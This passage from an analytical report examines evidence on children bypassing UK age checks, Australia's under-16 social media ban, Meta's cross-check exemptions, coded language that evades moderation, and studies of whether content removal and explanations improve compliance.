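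The online safety organisation Internet Matters reported in *The Online Safety Act*, published in May 2026, that 32% of children had bypassed an age check, a lower figure than BMG Research's. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16, according to PC Gamer's *I did catch my son using an eyebrow pencil*, while BMG Research surveyed children aged 11 to 17. In BMG Research's results, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had got past a check, compared with 43% of older children, so a younger sample should produce a lower total. The questions also differed, so the seven-point gap is no reason to think that either survey is wrong.

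The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that the findings are less alarming than they look, because the most common method was a false birth date, which 13% of children had used. The association represents companies that sell age checks, but BMG Research's results support its point, since most of these children had not faced a strong check. A false birth date can still let a child into an unsuitable service.

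Internet Matters found that 26% of parents had allowed their child to bypass an age check. According to PC Gamer, 17% had helped and 9% had knowingly ignored it. One mother helped her son get into a game because she knew the game and was happy for him to play it. Her reasoning seems similar to that of people who made their own exceptions to lockdown. She apparently accepted the aim of protecting children but thought she could judge the risk to her son better than a website could.

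### Whether doubting a check leads children to evade it

Children doubt tick boxes and get past them, but the survey does not establish that they get past them because they think the checks are for show. The ease of the check could explain both, since a tick box lets in nearly every child who wants to get in, and children will notice that it doesn't work. The evasion may also have come before the doubt, because getting past a tick box is the quickest way to learn that it is useless.

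The published totals do not show whether children who think a check is useless are more likely to get past it. If 54 of 100 children think a tick box is useless, 46 think it works, and half of each group tick it falsely, then 50 get past it and their opinions make no difference. The totals would be the same if all 50 were doubters. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to compare children who faced the same check and wanted the same thing but disagreed about whether the check was serious.

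Most children also seem to accept that age checks have a purpose. Of those who had encountered one, 68% thought it was there to make sure they were old enough and 56% to protect them from harmful or upsetting content. However, BMG Research's published results include no cynical answers, such as that the company wanted to look responsible or avoid a fine. The closest was that checks help to personalise content or adverts, which 29% chose. Children may doubt that a tick box works without doubting the motives behind it, and the survey can't show how many doubt both.

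BMG Research asked children who had got round a check what might make them less likely to do it again. Of these children, 44% chose checks that were harder to get round or felt more accurate, 40% chose the risk of a permanent ban and 39% chose a message to their parents. According to the summary, a "large majority" chose each of these, but none reached half. Fewer children (36%) chose a better understanding of the risks, and 12% said nothing would stop them.

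These answers suggest that barriers and penalties matter to many children, but the children are predicting their own behaviour and have already broken the rule. A child who says a harder check would work may find another site instead, as some of the children Ofcom tracked did. More information may also achieve less than children expect, because most of those who had got round a check could already name some of the dangers, and only 6% thought none of the listed risks applied to them.

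Friends probably matter too. Children who had got past a check most commonly learned how from friends their own age. The share who did so is 50% in the summary of BMG Research's report and 59% in the body, with no explanation for the difference. Children in the largest households were also more likely than only children to have got past a check (54% compared with 35%).

This resembles the traffic-light experiment, in which people who saw others break a rule became more willing to break it themselves. But a friend who explains how to get past a check makes doing so easier as well as more normal. In the illustrative model, c and L both fall, and a survey cannot separate the two changes.

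### Privacy as a separate motive

Some people who avoid age checks do not object to the rule. Ofcom interviewed a panel of 20 adults in October 2025 and found that almost all supported stricter checks in principle, but many worried about the security of their data. One said there was "no way" they would give their passport details to "a random website".

That fear has some basis. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

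In the illustrative model, reluctance to hand over a passport raises b, the benefit of breaking the rule, but does not change L, the sense of obligation. A government that mistook this reluctance for contempt might respond with stern messages about child safety, which would not sway people who already agree with them. A check that revealed less about the user would address the reluctance more directly.

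Among pornography users who had chosen not to prove their age, 96% told Ofcom they had at least one concern about personal data, and the share was the same among those who had ways of bypassing checks. These figures are hard to interpret without the same figure for people who completed a check, many of whom may have been just as worried. Some respondents may also have cited privacy because it is a more respectable reason to give a researcher than impatience or embarrassment.

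The methods people choose are more informative. One pornography company offered five methods, none of them face estimation. Of the checks its users completed, 55% estimated their age from an email address and 24% relied on their mobile phone company. Neither method requires users to show a document, but both are also quick, so users may have chosen them as much for convenience as for privacy. Another company withdrew digital identity services after a week because the process was long and users were giving up halfway.

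In BMG Research's survey, children's most common reason for using a VPN was to keep their activity private, which 30% of users chose, while 22% wanted to reach age-restricted websites, apps or games. Eight in ten said a VPN made them feel safer. But distrust of age checks does not seem to be why they use VPNs. Of the children who had encountered an age check, 74% of those who had used a VPN trusted the check to keep their information secure, compared with 69% of those who had not.

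Louisiana used a more private age check. It told a site only whether a visitor was over 18, which plausibly kept the person anonymous, and Pornhub stayed open there. Lang and colleagues found that searches changed in much the same way in Louisiana as in the states where Pornhub closed. If fear of exposure had been the main obstacle, Pornhub should have kept far more of its audience in Louisiana than in those states. Perhaps people in Louisiana did not know about the protection or did not trust it, or perhaps they were unwilling to take any extra step when XVideos required none.

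## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, concluded that the law covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Britain still lets social networks choose their own minimum age.

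Only the platforms have a legal duty. When the law took effect, a company that failed to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million. Neither children who keep their accounts nor their parents face a penalty. The law does not specify how platforms should check ages, although eSafety told them that relying on users to state their own age was not enough. The law covers accounts rather than viewing, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in.

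Enforcing the ban therefore requires eSafety to make the platforms act and the platforms to find the children. In the first few months, platforms did not ask many of the children their age, which makes the ban an unusually clear example of an unenforced rule.

Australian children had little reason to expect the ban to bring stricter age checks. Most platforms already had a minimum age of 13, but in February 2025 eSafety (2025) reported that children easily got round these limits because most services only asked them to state their age when they signed up.

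### Accounts and use after three months

The main evidence comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation. In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It surveyed 1,021 of these families again in March and April 2026, and compared both sets of answers from the 803 children who were still under 16. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the evaluation, advised on the analysis and reviewed the report. Stanford's involvement gives some protection against a conflict of interest, because eSafety enforces the law it is evaluating.

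The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share using those platforms fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, because many children use them without their own account. On YouTube, the share with accounts fell by ten points to 23.3%, but 73.6% of children still used it.

eSafety also followed individual children. Of the whole group, 37% had an account in both surveys, 5% had gained one, and 13% had gone from having at least one to having none. Most of that 13% carried on using the platforms without an account. Only 3% of all children had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms altogether.

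In both surveys, about three in five children used social media at least once a day. The law had made no difference to them, according to 65.4% of the children, though only 29% had expected this before it began.

The share of children using messaging services daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and more children used Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted. They seem to have added these services rather than switched to them, since they were using social media as often as before, though this could be the start of a move to services without the ban. The changes may also be partly seasonal, because the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second did not. eSafety had no comparison group to show how much children's habits change with the seasons.

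### Why children still had accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account on a restricted platform to explain why. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children with accounts |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
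| They got round the check by another method | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round it | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| The platform restored the account after an appeal | 2.5% |

Half of these children had an account on a platform that had never asked them to verify their age, so they could ignore the ban without having to route around it. Others were checked, but the software got their age wrong. They had not necessarily routed around the ban either, since a child can take an age check honestly and still pass.

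The 37.1% whose accounts gave an older age are harder to classify. eSafety counts them as having bypassed the ban, but some may have entered the false age years before it existed. A nine-year-old who claimed to be 13 in 2021 would be 14 in 2026, but the account would give their age as 18. That child got around the old age limit and could then ignore the ban without taking any new step to bypass it.

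About 26 of the 357 children used a VPN. Adding those who had a parent's help, opened a new account or used another method brings the total to 39%, if no child did more than one of these things. Somewhere between 12% and 39% of children with accounts therefore took deliberate steps to get around the ban. But eSafety suggests that few children needed workarounds because it was so easy to keep an account. If so, the low figure for VPNs doesn't show that children respect the law, and it could rise once platforms start checking ages properly.

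iTnews' *Australia's teen social media ban fails to clear first hurdle* describes a test by the company KJR that supports what the children said. Platforms did not check any of 50 accounts that claimed to belong to 16-year-olds. Real 16-year-olds are entitled to accounts, so a platform might reasonably accept the claim at first and look for signs of a younger user later. But 16 is also the obvious age for a younger child to claim.

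Some platforms that did check ages did it badly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from March, says that messages on some platforms encouraged children who had already said they were under 16 to try to pass an age check. Some platforms also let children retake a check they had failed, and parents often struggled to report an underage account.

### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

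In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, published in the medical journal *The BMJ* in June 2026, Barnes, Hall and colleagues tried to provide the comparison group that eSafety lacked. They recruited 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the law began and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterwards. They compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The groups should be much alike apart from whether the law applied to them, so a sudden difference in social media use at 16 would suggest that the law caused it.

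The comparison at the age-16 threshold showed no clear difference in how many teenagers used social media every day or how long they spent on it. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. These changes look like an effect of the ban, but the groups were small, and the formal comparison at the threshold gave p-values of 0.60 or more. Differences as large as those at the threshold would be common even if the law had no effect.

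The study could easily have missed a real effect, though. Barnes and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, such as 90% on one side of the threshold and 45% on the other. A reduction of 10 or 20 points would be a success for most public health policies, but this study was too small to detect one that size reliably. Also, teenagers who had turned 16 shortly before the second survey had spent most of the previous three months under the ban, which could have made the two groups more alike.

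Barnes and colleagues found that age checks were more common than eSafety's results might suggest. About two-thirds of the under-16s who used their own accounts had faced a check. But the most common kind asked them to state their own age. eSafety had told platforms that this was not enough, and British children also have little faith in it.

### Beliefs about what other people do

The ban seems to have changed children's views of what is normal more than their behaviour. In eSafety's first survey, 85.1% of children said it was quite or very true that most people their age used social media. Three months into the ban, 74.0% said so. The share who thought children without social media were missing out also fell, from 43.3% to 36.3%. One child aged 10 to 12 was sad about the ban but said "it took the pressure off having what everyone else has".

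Parents' views shifted in the same direction. The share who thought it was common for their child's peers to have accounts fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and fewer felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. In both surveys, about 28% worried that their own child would be left out.

These beliefs could matter because many people follow a rule only if enough others do, as almost a third of participants did in the traffic-light experiment. A child may find it easier to leave Snapchat if they think half the class has left, and parents may find it easier to say no if they think other families are doing the same. A weakly enforced law might then gradually change behaviour by changing what people expect of each other.

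It might also fail to, because children's use of the restricted platforms had barely fallen, and those who think their friends have left can find out otherwise by opening the app. eSafety suggests that the change in beliefs may have come from news coverage and conversations at home and school rather than from children seeing accounts disappear. If so, the change may fade with the publicity, as Americans' awareness of relaxed cannabis laws did, unless platforms start removing more accounts.

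Weak enforcement had not yet turned parents against the ban. About two-thirds supported it in both surveys (68.6%, then 68.1%), even though roughly half worried that it would not work well for every child. So people can keep supporting a rule that is not working, at least for a few months. But the ban restricts children, and eSafety did not ask them whether they supported it. On average, children thought 13.6 was the right age to have an account, while parents thought it was about 15.

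### Parents who did not know

Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about that use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase was clear only for parents with daughters and for those whose child was between 10 and 12.

Some of these children may have started hiding their social media use. One parent told eSafety that their child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may have assumed the ban was working and stopped asking. Parents may also have been unusually watchful during the first survey because of publicity before the ban, and then started returning to normal.

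Under a ban that platforms barely apply, some children may face the same risks as before with less help. A child who sees something frightening online may find it harder to tell a parent who thinks the child isn't on social media.

It also makes parents' reports a less reliable guide to whether the ban is working. In a survey of 898 parents in January and February, described in eSafety's March report, the share who said their child had an account fell by 18 points, from 49.7% before the ban to 31.3% after it. The fall in the children's own answers was 10 points. The samples differ, since the parents' survey covered children aged 8 to 15, but some parents may have wrongly believed that accounts were gone.

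### Whether the ban failed or was barely applied

People who accept these figures still disagree about what they mean. In a report carried by Newswav, Andy Burrows, head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, called copying Australia a "high stakes gamble" for the UK. He argued that the ban lets technology companies avoid responsibility without making children much safer. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* argues that the early results mostly reflect how willing the companies were to break the law. The Australian government has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*.

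The reasons that children gave support the second view. If a platform never asked a child to prove their age, the child's social media account is not evidence that age checks fail. The three-month results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every platform checked ages properly.

But supporters could excuse almost any result by saying the law was barely applied. The law relies on companies that benefit from having young users, so their reluctance was predictable. A ban that works only when companies cooperate willingly has a design flaw. If compliance were still poor after several years of strong enforcement, supporters would struggle to keep blaming the way the law was applied.

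Better enforcement would still not keep all children off the platforms, because the law restricts only accounts. In the second survey, roughly two in five children were using restricted platforms without an account of their own. Removing every underage account would not stop them or prevent other children from doing the same. But the law targets harms associated with having an account, and children who watch videos without one may avoid some of those harms. Critics who cite children's continued use and officials who cite closed accounts are partly talking about different things.

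The dispute will be easier to settle once platforms check ages seriously. If accounts then disappear and few children replace them, weak enforcement was the main reason for the early failure. If many children turn to VPNs, other people's accounts or unrestricted apps, Burrows's doubts will look stronger. Evidence from British children offers some support for both possibilities, since few said they had got past a strong check but many had chosen a service without one.

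### Enforcement during 2026

eSafety reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by early March 2026. Because these are counts of accounts, a child who loses two and keeps a third adds two to the total but is still on social media. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on at least some enforcement action by the middle of the year.

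In June, the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said big technology companies were "not doing enough to comply with the law" (AdNews, 2026, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*). The bill would also let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

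Better access to evidence makes a penalty more likely. If companies, like individuals, respond more to the likelihood of a penalty than to its size, the power to demand emails may improve compliance more than the larger fine.

On 20 October, The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reported that Communications Minister Anika Wells had announced legal action over the five platforms under investigation. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) quoted Wells as saying the commissioner was "using those powers to prepare her case". Two days later, de Guzman's *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (2026) reported a separate class action against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

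In early November, Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argued that the ban violated young people's freedom of political communication. Reddit raised concerns about privacy and political expression, and said that Reddit did not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

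Noah Jones, a former plaintiff who had since turned 16, told reporters that the ban was a step towards censorship and that the government had "masked it as this form of child safety". Jones was accusing the government of hypocrisy about the ban's purpose, not of failing to enforce it, and stricter enforcement would probably make someone with that view more hostile.

In December, Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 underage Facebook and Instagram accounts since the ban began (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). Wells replied that there were "still far too many kids on social media". Smalley reported on 7 December that eSafety was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were complying (*Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*, 2026).

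Later surveys should show whether this pressure has changed what children do. eSafety scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026, before the minister announced legal action, and its 12-month survey for November and December. It plans to use larger samples and to compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them. Barnes and colleagues also planned to survey the teenagers in their study again in December.

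## Content rules on social media platforms

The platforms that Australia told to keep out under-16s also ban everyone else from posting threats, hate speech and content that promotes eating disorders, among other things. They rely heavily on software to enforce these bans. In late 2021 Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, according to the Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that Meta funds to review its decisions. Platforms record what people post after a removal, so researchers can study behaviour instead of stated intentions.

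### Softer treatment for prominent accounts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said publicly that Facebook's standards applied to everyone, whatever their status or fame. *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, revealed that the company had exempted high-profile users from some or all of its rules through a system called cross-check, or XCheck. Facebook usually removed an ordinary user's post at once if it appeared to break a rule, but it left up posts by users on a cross-check list until someone had reviewed them again.

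The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users* cites the Wall Street Journal's findings that Facebook's system covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that most of the content it flagged received no further review.

Facebook had known about the problem since at least 2019. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal review from that year, which called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and said, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Facebook had also told the Oversight Board that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions" (Fortune, 2021).

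Meta has a reasonable case for checking some posts twice. The Board pointed out that if Meta made 100 million decisions a day with 99% accuracy, it would still make a million mistakes a day. Some people also face campaigns of false reports meant to silence them. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says the company's lists included human rights defenders and political dissidents for this reason. But the lists also included high-value advertisers, partly "to protect revenue", and until September 2020 most employees could add anyone to them.

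In a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board concluded that Meta's cross-check system seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta took more than five days on average to decide on a listed user's post, so a post that broke the rules could stay up during the period when most people would see it. Reviewers could also consider context and apply exceptions, which rarely happened for ordinary users. Meta defended the system as a way to avoid mistakes but gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than others.

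Cross-check could not have done much for everyone else. In 2021, Meta reviewed several thousand cross-checked items a day. Even if every review had prevented a wrongful removal, the program would have prevented less than 1% of the million daily mistakes in the Board's example.

### What Meta changed and what it refused

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. In its published responses, Meta agreed to separate, where it could, users listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons, to use reviewers who spoke the right language, and to clear its backlog. According to a later Board document, Meta cleared the backlogs and cut its list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half.

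Meta refused to label the accounts of listed politicians, business partners and celebrities, or to tell people who reported a post that special procedures applied to it. It argued that labels would make those accounts targets for abuse, and that drawing attention to a user's protection might "lead to an increase in harmful content". Meta therefore seems to have expected some prominent people to behave worse if they knew they were protected.

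The Board also wanted listed users to explicitly promise to follow the rules. Meta declined, saying in part that the rules already applied to everyone and that a separate promise might confuse people about who had to follow them.

Giving more people a second review is one way to end the favouritism without losing the protection. Meta had begun this by 2021, using software to pick posts, from any user, that seemed likely to be removed by mistake. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that in March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how to extend the programme to more users. Meta then invested further in a system that sends some decisions to several reviewers and follows the majority.

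Meta still used these lists in 2025. *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from a lawsuit brought by the state of New Mexico. The system covered 13,500 American users, groups and pages in November 2020 and more than 799,000 in August 2025. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Journal's figure of 5.8 million users in 2020 and Meta's own figure of about 660,000 users and entities in October 2021. The counts probably cover different lists or different kinds of protection, so the programme may not have grown 59-fold.

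In a recorded interview played in court in September 2026, Zuckerberg said that the rules were the same for everyone, that he had not seen the list, and that he was not sure whether Meta had adopted the Board's recommendations. He also disputed that the list undercut Facebook's public statements, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*.

The jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law almost 44 million times. At up to $5,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached $219 billion, but the judge set it at $25 billion (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The case was mainly about how Facebook handled personal data, though Rijo reports that the longest passage of the written judgment concerns cross-check. Meta has said it will appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving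 users*).

### Whether cross-check made ordinary users less compliant

The Board examined how Meta treated people's posts, and the jury decided whether Meta had misled its users. Their findings do not show whether ordinary users broke more rules after learning about cross-check, a question neither had to answer.

Cross-check might have made ordinary users who read about the lists feel less obliged to follow Facebook's rules. It could also have affected users who had never heard of the lists, if they saw a celebrity's abusive post stay up for days and concluded that such posts were acceptable. Because the system dates from 2013, this second effect could have begun years before the Journal's story, and a simple comparison of behaviour before and after September 2021 would miss it.

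The first effect would also be hard to isolate with such a comparison, because Meta was changing its enforcement at the same time. A rise in removals could mean that people were behaving worse or that the software was detecting more violations. The Cummings affair is a reason not to assume a large effect, since it damaged confidence in the government much more clearly than it damaged compliance.

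### Coded language

Some people route around a content rule by disguising their words and posting about the restricted subject anyway.

In 2012 Instagram restricted some tags that people used to share posts promoting eating disorders. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) found in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* that people began to use altered spellings of those tags, which became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags attracted more engagement than posts with the originals, and more of them dealt with self-harm and other signs of distress.

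The community may have seemed more extreme after the restriction because its membership changed. The people who bothered to learn new tags were probably the most committed members, while those with a passing interest may have drifted away. The average post would then become more worrying even if nobody's condition got worse and fewer people saw the posts. The researchers observed public posts after Instagram had acted everywhere, so they had no unrestricted community for comparison.

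Public posts also show little about what people thought of the rule. Someone who altered a tag might have thought Instagram cared only about its reputation, or might have agreed that the posts were dangerous but wanted to keep in touch with people who understood the illness.

Interviews provide better evidence about motives. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed TikTok creators who used coded language, often called "algospeak". The creators said moderation ignored context, made mistakes, seemed random and was biased against marginalised groups. Many used coded words to discuss subjects, such as sexuality, that they believed the software would wrongly penalise.

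Unlike the child who thinks a tick box is for show, these creators thought TikTok enforced its rules too much and in the wrong places. Many could accept a ban on sexual content, for instance, and still disguise a word in a video about being gay, because they did not think the ban was meant for them. Like the mother who helped her son past a game's age check, they trusted their own judgement of the rule's purpose more than the platform's.

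Creators have a reason to describe their own videos as harmless, and a small set of interviews cannot show how often people use coded language to protect legitimate speech rather than to hide abuse. Creators may also be wrong about how TikTok's software works. When a video gets few views, its creator can't easily tell whether TikTok suppressed it or viewers found it dull. If the next video uses coded words and does better, the creator may credit those words even if they made no difference.

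But it is reasonable to believe that moderation makes many mistakes. At the accuracy in the Oversight Board's example, Meta would wrongly act on or leave up a million posts a day. Platforms also change their rules with little warning. In April 2025 the Board rebuked Meta for how it had overhauled its content policies that January, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). A user who has seen a platform drop a rule overnight has less reason to think that the remaining rules are based on careful judgments about harm.

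How a platform should respond to coded words depends on why people use them. If people are hiding abuse, the platform may need software that recognises the codes. But if they are avoiding software that penalises innocent posts, recognising the codes would catch more innocent posts and give people a reason to invent new codes. In that case, the platform would do better to make fewer mistakes and offer a quick appeal.

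### Showing people the rules

People can break a platform's rules because they have not read them. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) tested whether displaying the rules helps. The study took place in Reddit's large science forum, where volunteer moderators remove jokes, abuse and personal anecdotes. Software randomly chose which discussions had a notice about the rules at the top.

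Newcomers were more likely to follow the rules in discussions with the notice, and more of them joined in, although a platform might expect a list of rules to put people off. Perhaps the notice reassured some newcomers, especially those who feared harassment, that somebody was keeping order.

Discussions were randomly assigned to get the notice, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The reason the notice worked is less clear. It could have told people something they didn't know, suggested that others in the forum followed the rules, or reminded them that moderators might remove their comments. The forum's moderators were unusually active, and the same notice on a forum where nobody removed anything might have no effect, or might backfire, as Keizer and colleagues reported for prohibition signs beside visible violations.

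### Deleting comments and warning their authors

The most detailed evidence on enforcement comes from Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. They analysed 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. Facebook could not ethically leave threats online at random, so the researchers looked for a natural comparison.

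Facebook's software gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, and other people could see it only by changing a setting. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. The researchers compared people whose comments scored just above the higher threshold with people whose comments scored just below it, much as Barnes and colleagues compared Australian teenagers on either side of 16.

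The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook sometimes deleted a comment with a lower score after users reported it, and other systems spared some comments with higher scores. The researchers allowed for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

effect of deletion = change in later behaviour ÷ change in the share of comments deleted

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing the threshold raises the share of comments deleted from 20% to 70%, and that authors just above it commit 0.05 fewer violations on average in the next week than authors just below it. Crossing the threshold changed whether the comment was deleted for only half of the authors, so the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations. The table shows the actual estimates.

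| Where the deletion took place | What the researchers counted afterwards | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | Comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Threads with 20 or fewer comments | All further comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| First-time offenders, next 7 days | Their comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
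| First-time offenders, next 7 days | All their comments and posts | 13 | −4.6 |

Among first-time offenders, deletion roughly halved detected violations in the following week, partly because they posted about a third less overall. After four weeks, there was no clear difference in how much they posted, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting 0.19 fewer of their comments per person. Repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, showed a similar fall of 0.28 over four weeks.

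Hiding comments had no clear effect on anyone's later behaviour. One possible reason is that Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them, so people whose comments were hidden might never have known. Hiding a comment can still limit the harm it does, but it can't teach people to write differently if they don't notice it. The hidden comments were also milder than the deleted ones, and according to the study, hiding might work better at a different threshold.

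Deletion also affected other people in short threads. After a deletion, Facebook hid or deleted 0.88 fewer comments by people other than the original author. Facebook left no sign of the deleted comment, so these people could not have been frightened by seeing someone punished. They may have behaved better because they had less to react to, either because the comment was gone or because its author had stopped arguing after the warning. This fits the effect of bad examples in the traffic-light experiment. In longer threads, deletion had no clear effect.

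The study was not randomised, but its comparison at the threshold provides much stronger evidence than comparing people who had comments deleted with people who did not. It covers only one country, one language and one rule, and one of its three authors worked at Meta.

Meta could use a similar design to study cross-check. When a listed user's post scores just above the threshold for removal, it may stay up for several days. Meta could compare the comments followers write during those days with comments by followers of a listed user whose post scored just below the threshold and drew no action. If the first group behaved no worse, the delay would be doing little to reduce compliance. This comparison would not show how people react to learning that the lists exist. To test that, Meta would need to tell some users about the lists and not others.

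### Explanations and fair treatment

When a platform removes a post, it can tell the author which rule the post broke. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed records of removed posts on Reddit. People who received an explanation were less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from automated tools seemed to work about as well as ones from human moderators, which matters for platforms that can't afford to pay a person to write each one.

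The explanations were not assigned at random. Moderators may have been more willing to explain removals to people who seemed to have made an honest mistake, and those people might have behaved better anyway. Forums that explain removals may also have clearer rules. The researchers adjusted for some differences between users and forums, but they couldn't measure whether a user had meant well.

Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) studied fairness more directly in *Social media governance*. They asked Facebook users who had broken a rule how fairly the company had treated them, then checked its records for later violations. Users who thought the process was fair broke fewer rules afterwards. Using company records is an advantage over most research on procedural justice, which relies on self-reported obedience.

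Even so, this is a correlation, and users who plan to break the rules again may be more likely to call the process unfair. A better test would randomly give some users a fuller explanation or an easier appeal, then compare later violations between the groups, counting all users regardless of what they thought of the process. Of these four studies, only Matias's was randomised, and it tested a notice about the rules rather than an explanation of a removal.

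Meta has since adopted a measure that would suit such a test. Users who commit a first, minor violation can have the strike removed if they complete a short lesson about the rule. Turner reports that more than 7.1 million Facebook users and 730,000 Instagram users became eligible in three months of early 2025. Of those who started the lesson, 80% on Facebook and 85% on Instagram finished it and had their account restrictions lifted.

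These high completion rates don't show that the lesson improves behaviour. They leave out people who never started. If only one in ten eligible Facebook users began the lesson, 8% of eligible users would have finished it. People also had a strong reason to click through to the end, whether or not they learned anything. To find out whether the lesson works, Meta could offer it to a random half of eligible users and compare later violations in the two halves.

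Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now also gives users more specific reasons when it restricts a post because a government has reported it as illegal. Over a year, the rate at which Meta notified people rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These figures don't measure whether people accepted the reasons or changed what they posted.

### Obedience or better disguises

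In most of these studies, researchers counted a violation only if the platform's software or moderators caught it. A person who learned to word threats in ways the software did not recognise would therefore appear to have stopped making them.

After Facebook deleted one of their comments, people returned to posting about as much as before but had fewer comments hidden or deleted. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues read this as evidence that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules without deterring them from commenting. But the records would look much the same if people had switched to coded language.

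Still, disguises would have to be very common to explain the whole result. Among 1,000 first-time offenders, deletion would prevent about 117 detected violations in a week. If a quarter of these violations still happened but the software missed them, the true reduction would be about 88, still more than a third of the 230 expected without deletion. Disguises also don't easily explain the improvement among other people in short threads, who had received no warning and had no new reason to disguise their words. Human reviewers could settle the question better than these calculations by reading a random sample of later comments for threats the software had missed, without knowing which commenters had received a warning.

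The Instagram and Facebook findings may also differ because they involve different kinds of users. Someone who writes a violent comment in an argument may be acting on impulse and have little reason to find wording that avoids detection. Members of a community built around an eating disorder want to find each other every day, and thousands of them can use the same new tag. In the illustrative model, b is high for each member, and c falls as the new spelling spreads. Enforcement should therefore produce the most coded language where people share a strong interest and depend on the platform to meet.

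Other people leave the platform. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied Reddit's 2015 ban of several forums, including two known for hate speech. Many users of those two forums stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used much less hate speech and did not simply carry the old forums' habits into new ones.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021) studied two other communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one of them, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, the users who moved also showed more signs of hostility and extreme views than before. A platform couldn't detect this change from its own records, which would show only that the users had left.

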